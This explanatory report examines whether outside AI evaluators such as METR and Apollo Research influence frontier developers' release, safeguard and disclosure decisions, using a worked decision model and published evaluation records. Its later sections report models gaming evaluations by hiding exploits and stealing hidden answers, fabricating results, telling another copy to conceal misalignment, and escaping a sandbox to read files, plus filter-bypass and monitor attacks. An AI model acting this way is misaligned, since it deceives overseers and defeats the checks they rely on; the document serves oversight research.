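# Whether independent AI evaluation organizations change frontier developers' decisions

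## Who tests frontier models, and who decides what happens next

Independent AI evaluation organizations are research groups, outside both the AI companies and government, that test the most capable AI models and review how the companies handle the dangers those models pose. METR and Apollo Research are the best known. They evaluate the work of frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. An evaluator might test how long a model can work on a computer without help, whether it can provide enough virology knowledge to assist an attacker, or whether it misleads the people supervising it. The results go to the developer and often to the public.

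Developers decide what happens after their models are tested. No independent evaluator has the authority to approve, delay or stop a training run, an internal use of a model or a release. Evaluators may influence these decisions, but developers are free to ignore them. How much influence evaluators have matters to anyone who relies on outside testing as a check on the companies.

The term "third-party evaluation" covers more than these groups. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, applies it to any assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organization distinct from the developer, which would include government testers. The UK's AI Security Institute runs tests much like METR's and Apollo's, but it is part of the government. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as equipping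 governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

### From a training snapshot to a release

Developers first train a frontier model to predict text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. In post-training, they show the model examples of good behavior, then give it tasks in simulated environments and reinforce whatever earns a high score. Throughout training, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A checkpoint may differ from the released model, so if outside evaluators test only a checkpoint, their results may not apply to the release.

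AI companies often start using a model internally well before the public hears of it. Staff put a promising snapshot to work as an agent, a model that takes actions on a computer over many steps instead of only answering questions. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes agents doing significant engineering inside AI companies and, where progress is easy to check, finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

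Formal tests come next. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a written policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy. When a model reaches a threshold, or comes close enough that staff can't rule out that it has, the developer adds more training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on questions and answers, monitoring of what agents do, and tighter security around the model's weights.

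RUSI distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model together with its interface, data pipelines, safety filters and the setting in which people use it. Evaluators learn what the model can do by testing it alone, but they have to test the system to learn what a member of the public could get out of it. A test that gives an alarming result on the model can give a fairly mild one on the system, and a developer can respond to the finding by changing either.

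Finally, someone inside the company approves the release, though who that is differs between companies. The developer releases the model with a system card, which reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they make their own case for how much risk their models and practices pose. These stages overlap, since testers may work on one snapshot while training continues on the next, and internal use goes on throughout.

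Outside evaluators usually test a model late, when it is nearly finished but not yet approved for release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes METR's own past work, along with that of Apollo and the UK institute, as focused on this pre-release testing. Other industries test products this way when the main danger is to the customer, as with cars and children's toys. But an AI agent can do harm before release. The paper gives the examples of an agent in internal use that sabotages research or copies its own weights off the company's hardware, and tests just before release do nothing to catch either. Testing late probably also limits what a finding can change. Once training is finished and a launch is in preparation, a developer can add a filter or correct a page of the system card fairly easily, whereas reopening the training is expensive.

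Both organizations have been pushing to be involved earlier in model development. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine intermediate snapshots of the model, the training environments, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. Apollo argued in a September 2026 post, listed on its *Our blog* page, that tests on the final snapshot could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

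METR has moved towards judging whole companies. It set out the plan in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) and carried out a first round the following spring. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave it more access to non-public information than earlier engagements had allowed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published in January before that round, concluded that even the best outside assessments lacked features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. That conclusion is a little out of date for METR's largest project, but it still describes the ordinary pre-release test reasonably well. A further step is the embedded evaluator, an outsider whose access to staff and internal systems is close to an employee's.

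### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Wikipedia's *METR* dates its formation to 2022 and names Beth Barnes as founder. METR's *Updates* record the announcement of a spin-out in September 2023, followed by the new name and standalone nonprofit status on December 4. It is a US 501(c)(3) charity.

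METR became known for measuring autonomy, meaning what an agent can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently, it has studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Its list of model evaluations runs from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR marks twelve of the fifteen entries as partnerships with the developer. The other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, involved no company. "Partnership" is a loose term, though. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces a statement in which METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

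METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees AI rules, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its donors, so it is not entirely separate from government. METR takes no payment for evaluations, but it does accept access to models and what it calls a significant quantity of free tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for model use.

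Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples included the free access that several companies provided for research even when no evaluation was under way, and METR's openness, at the time, to donations within limits from individual employees of AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by, or at the direction of, frontier AI company employees. METR still relies on companies for access, so a developer that fell out with METR could make its work harder, although it could not cut METR's pay.

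Apollo Research, which launched in May 2023, focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues its own aim while hiding this from the people who oversee it. *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* lists strategic deception, misaligned behavior and evaluation awareness as the targets of Apollo's pre-release tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines measurement of the other two because the model may behave well only during the test. Apollo argues that outsiders need to see inside the model to correct for this. The best-known early case in Apollo's *About Apollo* is OpenAI's o1, which Apollo tested in 2024 before its public release.

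Apollo spent its first years as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes legal responsibility for someone else's project. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It said a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. Investors led by 50Y provided seed money for a product arm, which now sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents. Philanthropy still funds part of the governance work and research. Apollo also created "mission seats" on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. At the time of the announcement, one of the board's three seats was a mission seat, held by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher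 known for his AI forecasts.

Apollo also differs from METR in charging for its work. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. The fee can't depend on the outcome, and Apollo refuses other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid, as they are in established industries. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and a common worry is that wanting repeat business will bias them. A rule against outcome-based fees does not remove that incentive. METR depends on developers for access, and Apollo depends on them for both access and income, though none of this shows that either organization has softened a finding.

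Among the smaller or more specialized groups, SecureBio tests for biological risks, Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave, and Redwood Research works on keeping untrusted models under control. A Redwood employee and a METR employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, in work reported in October 2026.

### Four decisions, and three grades of change

A finding from outside testing might change when a model comes out, what safeguards protect it, what the developer tells the public, or how the developer trains the model and uses it internally. People who ask whether such testing "works" often don't distinguish between these changes, which differ considerably in how much they burden a company and how much of them an outsider can see.

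Changing a release date can hurt a developer's revenue and competitive position, and the change is hard to observe unless the company had announced a date. Safeguards are easier to adjust and partly visible. Users notice a new filter, but hardly anyone outside the company would notice a better monitor on internal agents. Evaluators also expect safeguards to provide much of the safety. Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions* puts "Evaluations alone are insufficient" first in its list and calls for several layers of defense. Changes to public disclosures are the easiest to trace, because documents are dated and anyone can compare two versions, and they tend to burden the developer least. Decisions about training and internal use leave almost no public evidence, but if METR is right about the dangers before release, they include some of the most important decisions. A search for evaluators'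 influence will therefore find edited documents more easily than altered training runs, regardless of which is more common.

The evidence that an outside finding led to a change also varies in strength. For example, an outside evaluator might discover that a new model from Halden, an invented developer, can evade its monitor by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. If Halden rebuilds the monitor and says in its system card that the evaluator's report was the reason, that is an acknowledged change, meaning one the developer itself attributes to an outside finding.

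Suppose the evaluator reads a March 3 draft of Halden's risk report and objects to the sentence "the model does not conceal its actions". In the March 20 version, Halden changes this to "the model rarely conceals its actions", without explanation. This is a traceable change, meaning one that anyone can see by comparing dated versions of a document, model or safeguard from before and after the finding.

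A coincident change is one that followed an evaluator's finding but may have had another cause. For example, an evaluator might report bad results to Halden two days before a launch, and Halden might then postpone the launch to the following month without giving a reason. The report may have caused the delay, but Halden may instead have been short of chips, or a rival may have just released something better.

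A developer's acknowledgment of an evaluator's influence is good evidence but not proof, because the company benefits from appearing to listen and can credit the evaluator with a fix it had already planned. A traceable change shows that the text or the safeguard changed, but the motive still has to be inferred. That inference is stronger when the change closely matches the reviewer's feedback. Coincidence is unlikely to explain a developer altering the one word a reviewer objected to, but it could easily explain a longer report after a reviewer asked for "more rigor".

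When a developer makes a change after an outside evaluation, it is unusually hard to tell whether the evaluation caused it. The developer's own staff are generally testing the same model in the same weeks, with better access, and may have found the same fault first. Outside tests and new safeguards would also tend to arrive together even if nobody at the company read the evaluator's report. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body that several frontier developers set up, describes outside assessments as particularly valuable for models that are approaching or have reached capability thresholds. A developer's own framework already calls for stronger safeguards at those points. Similarly, after a serious incident, a company may invite investigators and start repairs in the same week, which makes the repairs look like a response to the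 investigation.

To judge whether an evaluator changed a developer's decision, one would want to know what the developer planned to do before it heard from the evaluator. Outsiders seldom know this, but they can sometimes find indirect evidence, such as a dated draft, a previously announced launch date, an account from someone who was present for the decision, or a fix to a detail that only the evaluator had raised.

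Public evidence can also understate evaluators' influence. A developer that expects an outside test may fix a problem beforehand, leaving no finding to link to the change. A reassuring result may persuade nervous executives not to delay a launch, but outsiders would see only that it went ahead on schedule. Confidentiality can hide influence too. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on and when the evaluation takes place, and they discuss it by codename. If a company dropped a plan after a conversation at that stage, there might be no public record of either.

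## How a finding can change a decision without a veto

An evaluator that can't block a release can still affect it by changing what the developer expects to lose by going ahead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two ways this might happen. Outside assessments give the company more evidence for its deployment decisions, and publishing them builds trust with everyone else. A small example with invented numbers illustrates how much effect each can have.

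### A worked example

Halden, the invented developer, has a new model ready. It can release the model now, or delay while its staff look for a serious flaw and repair it. Halden delays if

p × L > D

where p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, L is what Halden itself would lose by releasing a flawed model, and D is the cost of the delay. Say L is $200 million, mostly from lost customers and lawsuits, and D is $30 million. Halden then delays only if p is above 0.15, because 0.15 × 200 = 30. Before any outside test, its staff put p at 0.05. That makes the expected loss $10 million, so Halden plans to release.

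Now an evaluator runs a careful test, which catches 80% of serious flaws but raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Imagine 1,000 models like Halden's. Fifty have the flaw, and the test catches 40 of them. The other 950 are sound, but the test flags 95 of them. So 40 of the 135 alarms are real, and after an alarm p is about 0.30. Halden's expected loss is now about $59 million, so Halden delays, even though the alarm is more likely to be false than true.

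If the evaluator has only a few days, its test might catch just 30% of flaws while its false alarm rate stays the same. Then 15 of 110 alarms are real, p rises only to about 0.14, and the expected loss is about $27 million. Halden still releases on schedule, even though the warning nearly tripled its estimate of the risk.

An evaluator can make a warning count by reducing false alarms as well as by catching more flaws. If the rushed test still caught only 30% of flaws but flagged 5% of sound models instead of 10%, an alarm would put p at 0.24 and Halden would delay. An evaluator who is short of time may therefore do better to confirm one bad result thoroughly than to report several uncertain ones.

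*Frontier AI Auditing* describes how evaluators are often short of time. Sometimes they also lack the right model. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen examples) and never had the version OpenAI released. In its system card, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would need both fine-tuning and the released version.

Publishing a test's result can make up for some of the test's weakness. Suppose the evaluator publishes the rushed test's warning, and releasing against a public warning would cost Halden another $3 million in reputation. The expected cost of releasing rises from $27.3 million to $30.3 million, which is more than the cost of delaying. Halden therefore delays, even though it has learned nothing new about the model. The extra $3 million changes the outcome only because the decision was already close. If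 the expected loss had been $20 million, Halden would have released despite the bad press.

Publication also affects whether Halden wants the test. Without a test, Halden expects to lose $10 million. With the rushed test and a public warning, it has an 11% chance of an alarm and a $30 million delay, and a 3.5% chance that the test misses a flaw that later costs $200 million. Its expected loss is then $10.3 million, so it would do slightly better to turn the evaluator away. The careful test lowers the expected loss to about $6 million, so inviting the evaluator is in Halden's own interest. Where testing is voluntary, an evaluator who insists on publishing weak results may therefore not get access to the next model. A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping control of publication, as OpenAI does when it reviews and approves evaluators' reports.

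Even a private warning can increase the legal risk of going ahead. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out that a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and didn't respond appropriately may help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. They also suggest that published reviews could ease the pressure to race. Some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their rivals have released, so evidence that the rivals are taking precautions could reduce the disadvantage of waiting, which would lower D in the example. Both effects are plausible, but they are predictions about a kind of review that was still mostly a proposal when the paper appeared.

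Halden may also have cheaper options than delay. Suppose it could spend $8 million on a filter that halves the chance of the loss. Before any test, the filter would reduce expected losses by only $5 million, so it isn't worth buying. After the rushed test's private warning, it would reduce them by almost $14 million, so Halden adds the filter and releases on schedule. If companies reason anything like this, weak findings should change safeguards more often than they change release dates.

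### Whose losses count

So far, L has included only Halden's own losses. But if a flaw helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no connection to the company. Suppose the total loss to society would be $2,000 million. A decision-maker who counted all of it would face an expected loss of $100 million at the original p of 0.05, and would delay even without an evaluator's finding, assuming that waiting still costs $30 million. Waiting could cost society more than that if the model would have done a lot of good in the meantime.

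This second decision-maker needs evaluators to give it a good reason to release, whereas Halden releases unless someone gives it a good reason to stop. It will release only if p falls below 0.015. A clean result from the careful test lowers p to about 0.012, which is enough. A clean result from the rushed test leaves p at about 0.039, so the decision-maker keeps waiting.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the advocacy group ControlAI, argues that outside evaluators leave the public to prove that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. The author also argues that evaluations are of little use without laws against deploying dangerous systems, and quotes Apollo's theory of change, which starts from the assumption that regulations require outside audits and action on worrying results.

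The example supports part of the essay's argument, because no test, however good, gives Halden a reason to care about the $1,800 million that other people would bear. But the essay goes too far in saying that evaluation depends entirely on law, since the careful test delayed Halden's release without any law. One reader replied that existing evaluators also make such laws easier to pass, because legislators would only have to make a voluntary arrangement compulsory.

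People inside a company may also disagree about how much harm to outsiders should count. Homewood and colleagues suggest sending detailed findings to the board, and to bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A director who worries more about the public than the launch team does might want to delay a launch over a finding the team would accept, but won't have that chance if the evaluator's report goes only to the team.

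### Fixing problems because a test is coming

An outside test can influence a developer before it takes place. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and recommend that companies run an internal review first to fix problems before the outside reviewers arrive. The research comes from other industries, but its findings probably apply at least partly to AI engineers.

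Suppose Halden's engineers know that the careful test is coming and fix enough flaws beforehand to cut p from 0.05 to 0.02. If the test still raises an alarm, p rises to only about 0.14, because with fewer real flaws to find, a larger share of the alarms are false, so Halden releases. Expecting the test led the engineers to remove more than half of the risk, even though the release looks to an outsider like a company ignoring its evaluator.

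The preparation may be narrower than it looks, though. Engineers who know what a test measures may fix only the behaviors it covers and leave similar ones alone. The model would then pass without being much safer, and the test would be worse at finding the remaining problems.

### Softening findings to keep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes an implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them future access. Uninvited researchers face pressure too, since those who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive review terms in contracts could also discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

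A reader of Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment* compared the evaluators' position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that, the reader said, stayed quiet about Enron's fraud because Enron was too big a client to lose. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, agreed that this tension was "pretty concerning". He added that Redwood could survive being shut out by developers because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with them.

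The pressure doesn't have to involve a threat. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators and lab employees often share social networks and similar views about AI risk. An evaluator might sincerely come to see a worrying result the way friends at the company do. Employees may also withhold information from reviewers, for reasons that Homewood and colleagues say include fear of retaliation and the wish to protect high pay, although they also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told management.

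It is much harder to show that anyone has softened a finding. The ControlAI adviser says insiders have reported that they would lose access if they publicly opposed the companies, but doesn't name them or describe a particular case. Evaluators also have a reason to resist pressure to soften findings, since their endorsement is worth little if people stop believing it. Homewood and colleagues make the same point about auditors, whose clients usually want a reputable firm.

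Softening, if it happens, mainly makes clean results less reliable. Suppose the evaluator with the careful test keeps quiet about half of its alarms, chosen at random. The alarms it reports are as reliable as before, so Halden still delays after hearing one. But when the evaluator reports no alarm, the chance of a flaw is about 0.032 instead of 0.012, and nobody outside the evaluator can tell. An evaluator might also tell the developer everything and soften only the published version. The developer would then know as much as before, but it would no longer face the public pressure that tipped Halden's close decision.

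### Unearned reassurance

Developers want outside tests partly for reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum writes that such assessments may help "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". That confidence is reasonable if the test would probably have caught a problem. In the example, a clean result cuts p from 0.05 to 0.012 if the test was careful, but only to 0.039 if it was rushed. A customer who reads that independent experts tested the model and found nothing serious can't tell whether the test was careful or rushed, and may then trust the model with work the customer would otherwise have kept from it.

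Evaluators generally know that their tests can't certify safety. The UK's AI Security Institute says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the worst behavior found in a test is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do. These caveats may not reach the public. The ControlAI adviser worries that people read even the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent. Homewood and colleagues warn that a mistaken pass also creates a false sense of security among a company's own staff, who might then check less carefully.

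Evaluators could guard against this by saying when they lacked the access to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. A harsher approach is to mark the developer down for secrecy, but Buck describes how this can backfire. The ratings site AI Lab Watch initially scored Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible. They may have been right, since a company can be both secretive and secure. But if evaluators make their best guess instead, a company with problems scores better by not disclosing them.

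### What the example leaves out

A model like this can't show how often evaluators change real decisions, because the answer depends on numbers that outsiders don't have. If delay cost Halden $25 million, even a private warning from the rushed test would lead it to delay, but at $60 million it would release despite a private warning from the careful test. Real companies may never calculate these figures, and the people deciding may disagree about all of them.

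The choice between releasing and delaying is also too simple. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more detailed model of releasing an AI that is good at hacking, in which defenders race to patch software before attackers exploit it. In that model, giving defenders the AI first worked better than releasing it to everyone at once or withholding it from everyone. But even there, the estimates of how much AI would help each side came from a panel of language models.

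The example also assumes that the developer didn't already know the evaluator's result. If Halden's own staff had run the careful test and seen the alarm, p would have been 0.30 before the evaluator's report, and the report would have changed nothing.

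## Tests before release: what the published reports show

METR's list of model evaluations is one of the longest public records of outsiders testing frontier models, so it is a good place to look for decisions that changed. All twelve evaluations that METR carried out in partnership with developers cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. On its *Featured Research* page, METR also names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but its list of evaluations has no report on a model from any of them. Apollo's tests, including those of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are separate from METR's.

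### When the reports came out

The table compares METR's publication dates with the dates on which the developers released the models to the public.

| Model | Developer | Public release | METR's report | Timing of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | OpenAI, Anthropic | March 14, 2023 | March 17, 2023 | 3 days after release |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13, 2024 | August 7, 2024 | 86 days after |
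| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | Same day |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | October 30, 2024 | 132 days after |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1 | Anthropic, OpenAI | October 22 and December 5, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | 101 and 57 days after |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | Same day |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | April 4, 2025 | 39 days after |
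| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 9, 2026 | June 26, 2026 | 13 days before |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 22, 2026 | September 22, 2026 | Same day |

METR published six of the twelve reports on release day, one three days after release, and four between five weeks and four months after. Only the report on GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the model, if Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* has the release date right. The late reports all date from August 2024 to April 2025, and every partnership report since has appeared on or before release day.

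This timing limits the kind of public pressure that settled Halden's close decision in the worked example. Customers and journalists can't put pressure on a release decision if they read the warning only once the model is out. In eleven of the twelve cases, METR could have influenced the release itself only in private. A late report could still affect the next model or the safeguards the developer adds after release.

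### What the developers had already seen

A developer may know an evaluator's results long before the public does. OpenAI described METR's work on GPT-4 in the system card it published with the model, three days before METR's own post. METR dates its GPT-4o report August 7, 2024, months after the model's May launch but one day before OpenAI published the system card. The report's date therefore probably has more to do with OpenAI's publication schedule than with how long the testing took. It doesn't show whether OpenAI had METR's results at launch, and the dates of the late reports on Claude models don't show whether Anthropic had those results at launch either.

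Under the terms of the four most recent evaluations, the developer could read the findings before it released the model. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR accepted the same condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* also mentions a non-disclosure agreement and a legal review for GPT-5. Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5.

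It is harder to establish how long before, and so how much the developer could still have changed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than it had to GPT-4. OpenAI provided the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety restrictions. METR used both through an API, which let it send requests to the models without holding their weights. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the model in Codex, its coding tool, and updated its answers to the questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report.

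METR began its usual measurement of GPT-5.6, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The more than 100 tasks would take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated repeatedly. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

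To see why this spoiled the measurement, consider an invented example in which a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds 70% of the time and its horizon is above 20 hours. If the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, the model succeeds on three of the remaining six, or 50%, and its horizon is 20 hours.

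METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

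The best way to score stolen answers isn't obvious. Counting every one as a failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also believes the prompts and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate partly reflects the test.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It had no usable measurement of its own, so it relied on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but it makes the judgment less independent, because OpenAI supplied some of the evidence about its own model.

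METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that a company able to catch and report such behavior would probably also catch worse behavior, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It approved of OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use and its decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions.

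By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test cannot show whether a model misbehaves less or only hides it better, because finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, as R&D World reported. OpenAI may well have disclosed this even without METR, because it had already seen misbehavior through its own monitoring and had passed the incidents on to METR.

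### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 was narrower. METR had API access to the model for ten business days and tried to determine whether using it would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that work while Anthropic was developing the model (METR, 2026).

METR tested the model on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a set of conceptual arguments to test the model's reasoning. The speedrun gives a clear score, but weighing arguments is probably closer to the judgment researchers need when they decide what to try next.

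METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell which words, if any, Anthropic changed.

METR published the summary on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR's work was more limited than that might suggest, since it did not try to verify whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold in its policies and did not assess whether the model had good or bad alignment properties.

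Customers could easily miss those limits. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design near the top as external evaluators that tested the model before release. Someone who read only that might assume METR had checked the model's safety in general. Anthropic did acknowledge that current evaluations can't identify every potential failure before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

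An earlier METR test, of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, also concerned automated AI research. METR gave a pre-release snapshot of the model an unpublished machine-learning task, so the model was unlikely to have seen the solution in training. According to an entry about METR on the hugobowne GitHub site, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, implement and test the insights the model found. But the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

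A developer could use this result to argue for either more or less caution. The increase from two insights to four suggests rapid progress towards automated research, but the poor judgment suggests that people still need to direct the work. A single task is weak evidence for comparing two models.

### Counting the changes

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention any change that OpenAI made because of the evaluation. Anthropic's summary of Opus 5.5's research abilities cites outside testing only as agreeing with Anthropic's own view. Neither case includes dated versions of a document or safeguard that readers could compare to find a change.

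Help Net Security reported that Opus 5.5 launched with a new classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. METR was testing research ability, however, so there is no good reason to count the classifier as a response. The two evaluations that can be graded therefore show no acknowledged, traceable or coincident changes. The table's other ten rows can't be graded from their dates, so this count leaves them out.

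These evaluations are also a poor test of whether developers respond to evaluators, because METR found little that called for a response. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR thought that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model spreads copies of itself beyond human control. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, to be a low-risk incremental improvement. METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below OpenAI's Critical threshold, and Anthropic described METR's findings on Opus 5.5 as consistent with its own.

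All four results, as METR or the developer described them, supported the planned release. So these releases would probably have gone ahead whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to delay them.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with the company's conclusion about automated research. It wrote much the same about Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and about Opus 5.5 three weeks later. METR may have confirmed three sound conclusions, or it may have lacked the time and access to find errors in them.

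### Weaknesses that developers fixed

Changes that developers acknowledge are easier to find when testers attack a model's safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

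In the same post, OpenAI described more than a dozen reports from the UK's AI Security Institute on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. The institute had tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI said some of the reports led to changes in its engineering, policy enforcement and classifier training. Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had found a general method for getting harmful requests past its filters, and Anthropic restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness.

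Government staff prompted these fixes, so they are only indirect evidence about METR and Apollo. But they suggest that developers are more likely to act on problems their engineers can fix. A tester who gets past a filter can give the company's engineers a method to reproduce, block and try again, while a time horizon of 11 hours gives them no specific fault to repair. Fixing a filter is also cheaper than postponing a launch, as it was for Halden.

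Such stories probably exaggerate how reliably companies respond, since a company has much less reason to write about a weakness it decided not to fix.

Outside testers can also add to what a developer discloses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. Because Anthropic attributes the observation to its partner, this counts as a small but acknowledged change to public disclosures.

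### Tests without reports, and findings that stay private

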